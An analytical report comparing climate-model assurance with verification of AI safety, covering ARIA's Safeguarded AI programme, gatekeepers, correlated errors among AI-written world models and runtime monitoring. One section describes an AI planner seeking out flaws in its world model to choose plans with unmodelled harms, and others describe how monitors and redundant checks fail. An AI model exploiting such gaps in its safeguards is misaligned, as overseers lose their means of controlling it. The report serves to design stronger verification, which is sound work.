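Engineers can build world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues think this gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions. For economies, ecosystems or human users, they expect AI will have to learn or write much of the model. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, language models increasingly write world models as code, which people can inspect and rerun. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such models could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

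Climate models fall short of Level 4 on this scale, because a sound simplification must allow for everything the real system could do, and parameterisations give only averages. Yet one of the paper's examples is an AI "climate agent" that would design geoengineering schemes and prove that they stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. A proof based on current models would deserve little trust, because nearly all of them get the warming pattern of the tropical Pacific wrong.

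Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply, convincingly, that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. Such an AI has to predict only the parts of the world that its plan uses, and it can correct itself along the way, whereas a verifier has to cover every route to harm.

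### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which AI would help experts build world models and a "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only within limits that the verifier had checked. Because every guarantee would depend on the world models, teams of people would have to audit them. The first applications were to be in fields that scientists understood well and could in principle predict, such as balancing an electricity grid.

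In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models seemed likely to acquire the necessary skills soon without that work. The programme then dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

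*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme will end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's cybersecurity funding as open.

Software is a sensible place to start, because a program running on a known processor is close to a closed system. Ammann cites a US military project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter. But the model can be incomplete even for software. Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

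Ammann names climate and epidemic modelling as later applications but suggests that verifiers may have to check such models for consistency instead of correctness. That is a realistic aim. A consistency check could have automatically caught CMIP7's mismatched ozone files, though it would not reveal a process that every model omits.

### What each climate practice relies on

Dalrymple and colleagues already ask for expert audits, explicit uncertainty and monitoring. The parallels with climate science below are this report's inferences, not their recommendations.

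| Climate practice | Condition it relies on | Whether AI verification meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Common baseline tests | All models can run the same experiment, and it bears on their intended use | They can run it, but its relevance is often doubtful |
| Disclosure of tuning and ancestry | Developers know what shaped the model | Yes for its prompts and revisions, mostly no for the AI that wrote it |
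| Held-back data | The developer has not seen the test | Yes where new data arrive often, otherwise hard to establish |
| Several lines of evidence | Their errors have different causes | Only if different methods and people produce them |
| Open review | Reviewers have access, time and the right to an answer | Partly |
| Graded confidence | Users treat weak and strong findings differently | Not if a certificate just says pass or fail |

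Common tests are easy to run on world models written as code, and they can find basic faults. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined simulated websites that AI had written for training other AI systems. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible at first, but three rounds of automatic checking and repair raised this to 90.7%. Like CMIP's file checks, such tests show that a simulation works but do not show whether it resembles reality.

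More useful tests would copy CMIP's abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide by making the same large change in every world model and comparing the responses. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* why prediction alone is not enough. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case for a self-driving car also requires knowing what will happen if visibility or the car's sensors get worse.

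Tuning should be easier to disclose for world models than for climate models, because software can log every prompt, failed test and revision. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to preserve failed attempts as well as successful ones, which would give reviewers a record of rejected versions that climate modellers rarely publish. Shared ancestry is harder to trace, because two world models with no code in common may still inherit the same misconception from an AI's training data, which companies rarely disclose in full.

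It is also hard to keep test data out of a model's training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave three companies' models 568 forecasting questions about events that had already happened, and found a pattern consistent with some answers having leaked into training. Fresh data solve this problem. An electricity grid produces new data every day, so its operators could score a world model's forecasts as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did. However, those data come from the grid as people run it now, and an AI system may run it differently. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create unfamiliar situations.

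Openness will vary between uses. ARIA releases its tools openly by default, but companies may keep applications secret, and publishing a detailed model of a power grid could help attackers. AI could also produce models faster than most experts could audit them. Ammann cites an AI system that rewrote a 16,000-line scientific program, a job estimated to take a person between two and 17 weeks. The most important IPCC rule for certifiers to borrow is that authors must answer every substantive objection in writing. The false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers survived review because nobody enforced this rule.

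A certificate also needs a statement of confidence in the world model, separate from the proof. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is adequate, and reviewers are 95% sure that it is. The overall chance of harm could still be about 5%. Even the IPCC's "virtually certain" allows a 1% chance of error, which is 10,000 times the limit in the proof.

### Five models with the same blind spot

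A developer might try to reduce this doubt by building several world models and blocking any action that at least one of them classifies as dangerous. Suppose each of five models misses a certain hazard with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, all five miss it with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases.

Now suppose a shared component makes all five models miss the hazard in the same 5% of cases. Even if each model's miss rate is still 10%, all five miss it in at least 5,000 of 100,000 cases. Using five models instead of one then at best halves the failure rate, and adding another 50 with the same component could not bring it below 5%.

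Dalrymple and colleagues multiply the failure rates of redundant components only if the failures are independent. Applying this condition to world models written by the same AI is an inference, but good evidence from ordinary software supports it.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program separately, and found that the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and included only programs that passed 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous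 parts of the specification given to all the agents.

Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority vote. But if the programs had failed independently at the rates seen in this experiment, the average group would have failed less than once. A developer who assumed independence would have underestimated the average group's failures by a factor of more than a hundred.

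Using AI from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, which is a particular concern if one AI audits another's world model.

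*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. That figure probably exaggerates their shared faults, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. All these studies tested answers to questions, so they do not give a joint failure rate for world models.

Certifiers could estimate that rate by planting known hazards and counting how often all the models missed the same one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds a useful step for ordinary programs, examining the faults by hand, because failures that look different may have the same cause. A few hundred planted hazards would reveal a joint failure rate of 5%. But showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 hazards with no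 joint misses, and people can plant only hazards they have thought of.

Building the models from different sources would be better. One team could work from engineering drawings, another from operating records and a third from accident reports, much as Sherwood and colleagues combined separate lines of evidence on climate sensitivity.

### An optimiser finds the errors

An AI system that plans with a world model may search for the model's mistakes, even without any intention to deceive, whereas the climate does not. Suppose the system compares 1,000 plans, and the model fails to predict a serious harm in ten of them. If leaving out the harm makes those ten score highest, the system will choose one of them every time, even though the model's predictions are correct for 99% of the plans.

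Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured this effect in games. A language model wrote a game's rules as code, and a planning program used this code as its world model to choose moves. The code passed its acceptance test if it matched the real game throughout a sample of random play. Aguilar Martín then added a rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A world model without this rule could pass the test, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions the planner visited. Yet the planner using it won only 40% of its games, compared with about 50% for a planner with the correct rules.

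The expected damage from a missing rule follows a simple formula:

damage = cost of lacking the rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here r is the share of random games in which the rule matters, and N is the number of games in the test. A test of 200 games has a 0.6% chance of missing a rule with an r of 2.5%, but about an 82% chance of missing one with an r of 0.1%.

When the written description left out the rule, neither of the two language models tested inferred it from examples of play, even when given more examples. Five world models written from the same incomplete description would therefore probably all lack the rule.

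Testing the model on states that a planner reaches worked better. In another game, designed to show the problem, a faulty model passed a test of 2,000 random games without an error, but an agent that planned with it then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. This is a good reason to test world models on the plans that an AI system prefers. But the test compares the model with the true rules, and nobody has those for an untried plan on a real power grid.

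### Where the climate comparison fails

The true value can lie outside an ensemble's spread. If five world models give accident probabilities between 1 and 3%, the true probability could still be 10%. The IPCC can use a "likely" range because planners can allow for outcomes outside it. A safety proof, however, needs an upper bound that holds even in the worst case the specification covers. The climate models' failure in the tropical Pacific shows how far an ensemble can be from providing such a bound.

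Climate assessments also take years, while new AI systems appear every few months. ARIA changed its programme twice between November 2025 and May 2026 because AI had advanced faster than expected. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that developers can reuse specifications and proof methods, so that checking each new system takes less work. Reusing the world model is riskier, because a better AI may find actions that the old model was never meant to cover, even though the grid itself stays the same.

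### Proofs across several models, and monitoring

A verifier can require the specification to hold in every credible world model instead of averaging across them. Suppose the limit on the chance of harm is 0.5%, and a plan's risk is 0.01%, 0.01% and 1.2% in three models. The average, 0.41%, is within the limit, but the verifier rejects the plan because it fails in the third model. Adding a duplicate of any model doesn't change the verdict, as with minimax regret.

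Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such sets of models. They also suggest that the proof cover a whole range of possible human behaviours, because an accurate model of human behaviour would be too complex to understand. Manski makes the related point that, in policy research, weak assumptions give wider bounds but are easier to agree on.

The difficulty is deciding which models are credible. If the proof must hold in every model, one extreme model can block every useful action. That gives developers a reason to leave it out, so someone else should choose the models. The requirement also offers no protection against a hazard that all the models omit.

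Monitoring can catch some of those hazards. Dalrymple and colleagues propose comparing observations with the world model while the AI system is running, and handing control to a simpler backup if the two don't match. A backup is needed because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it would have to pass verification again or stop. The time limit keeps n small in the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ.

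Monitoring works only if it detects the mismatch before it causes harm. A car's sensors may detect fog in time, but a monitor that measures only what the world model includes could miss a danger that the model leaves out. Developers should therefore choose some measurements independently of the model. Climate scientists have such a check in the satellite record of Earth's energy imbalance, though they can't switch to a backup system if it reveals a mismatch.

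### Expert panels do not certify models

Two international efforts already resemble the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, summarises research on the capabilities and risks of AI. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess evidence for governments.

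Both can report whether researchers think world models are reliable in general. Certifying a particular model is closer to approving an aircraft design, and the IPCC has never done this for a climate model. The certifier needs access to the model and its test results, a stated use to judge it against, and the power to refuse certification.

Britain does not yet have independent verification of AI safety claims. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed it among the things missing from AI regulation, along with legal powers to gain access to models and to stop them.
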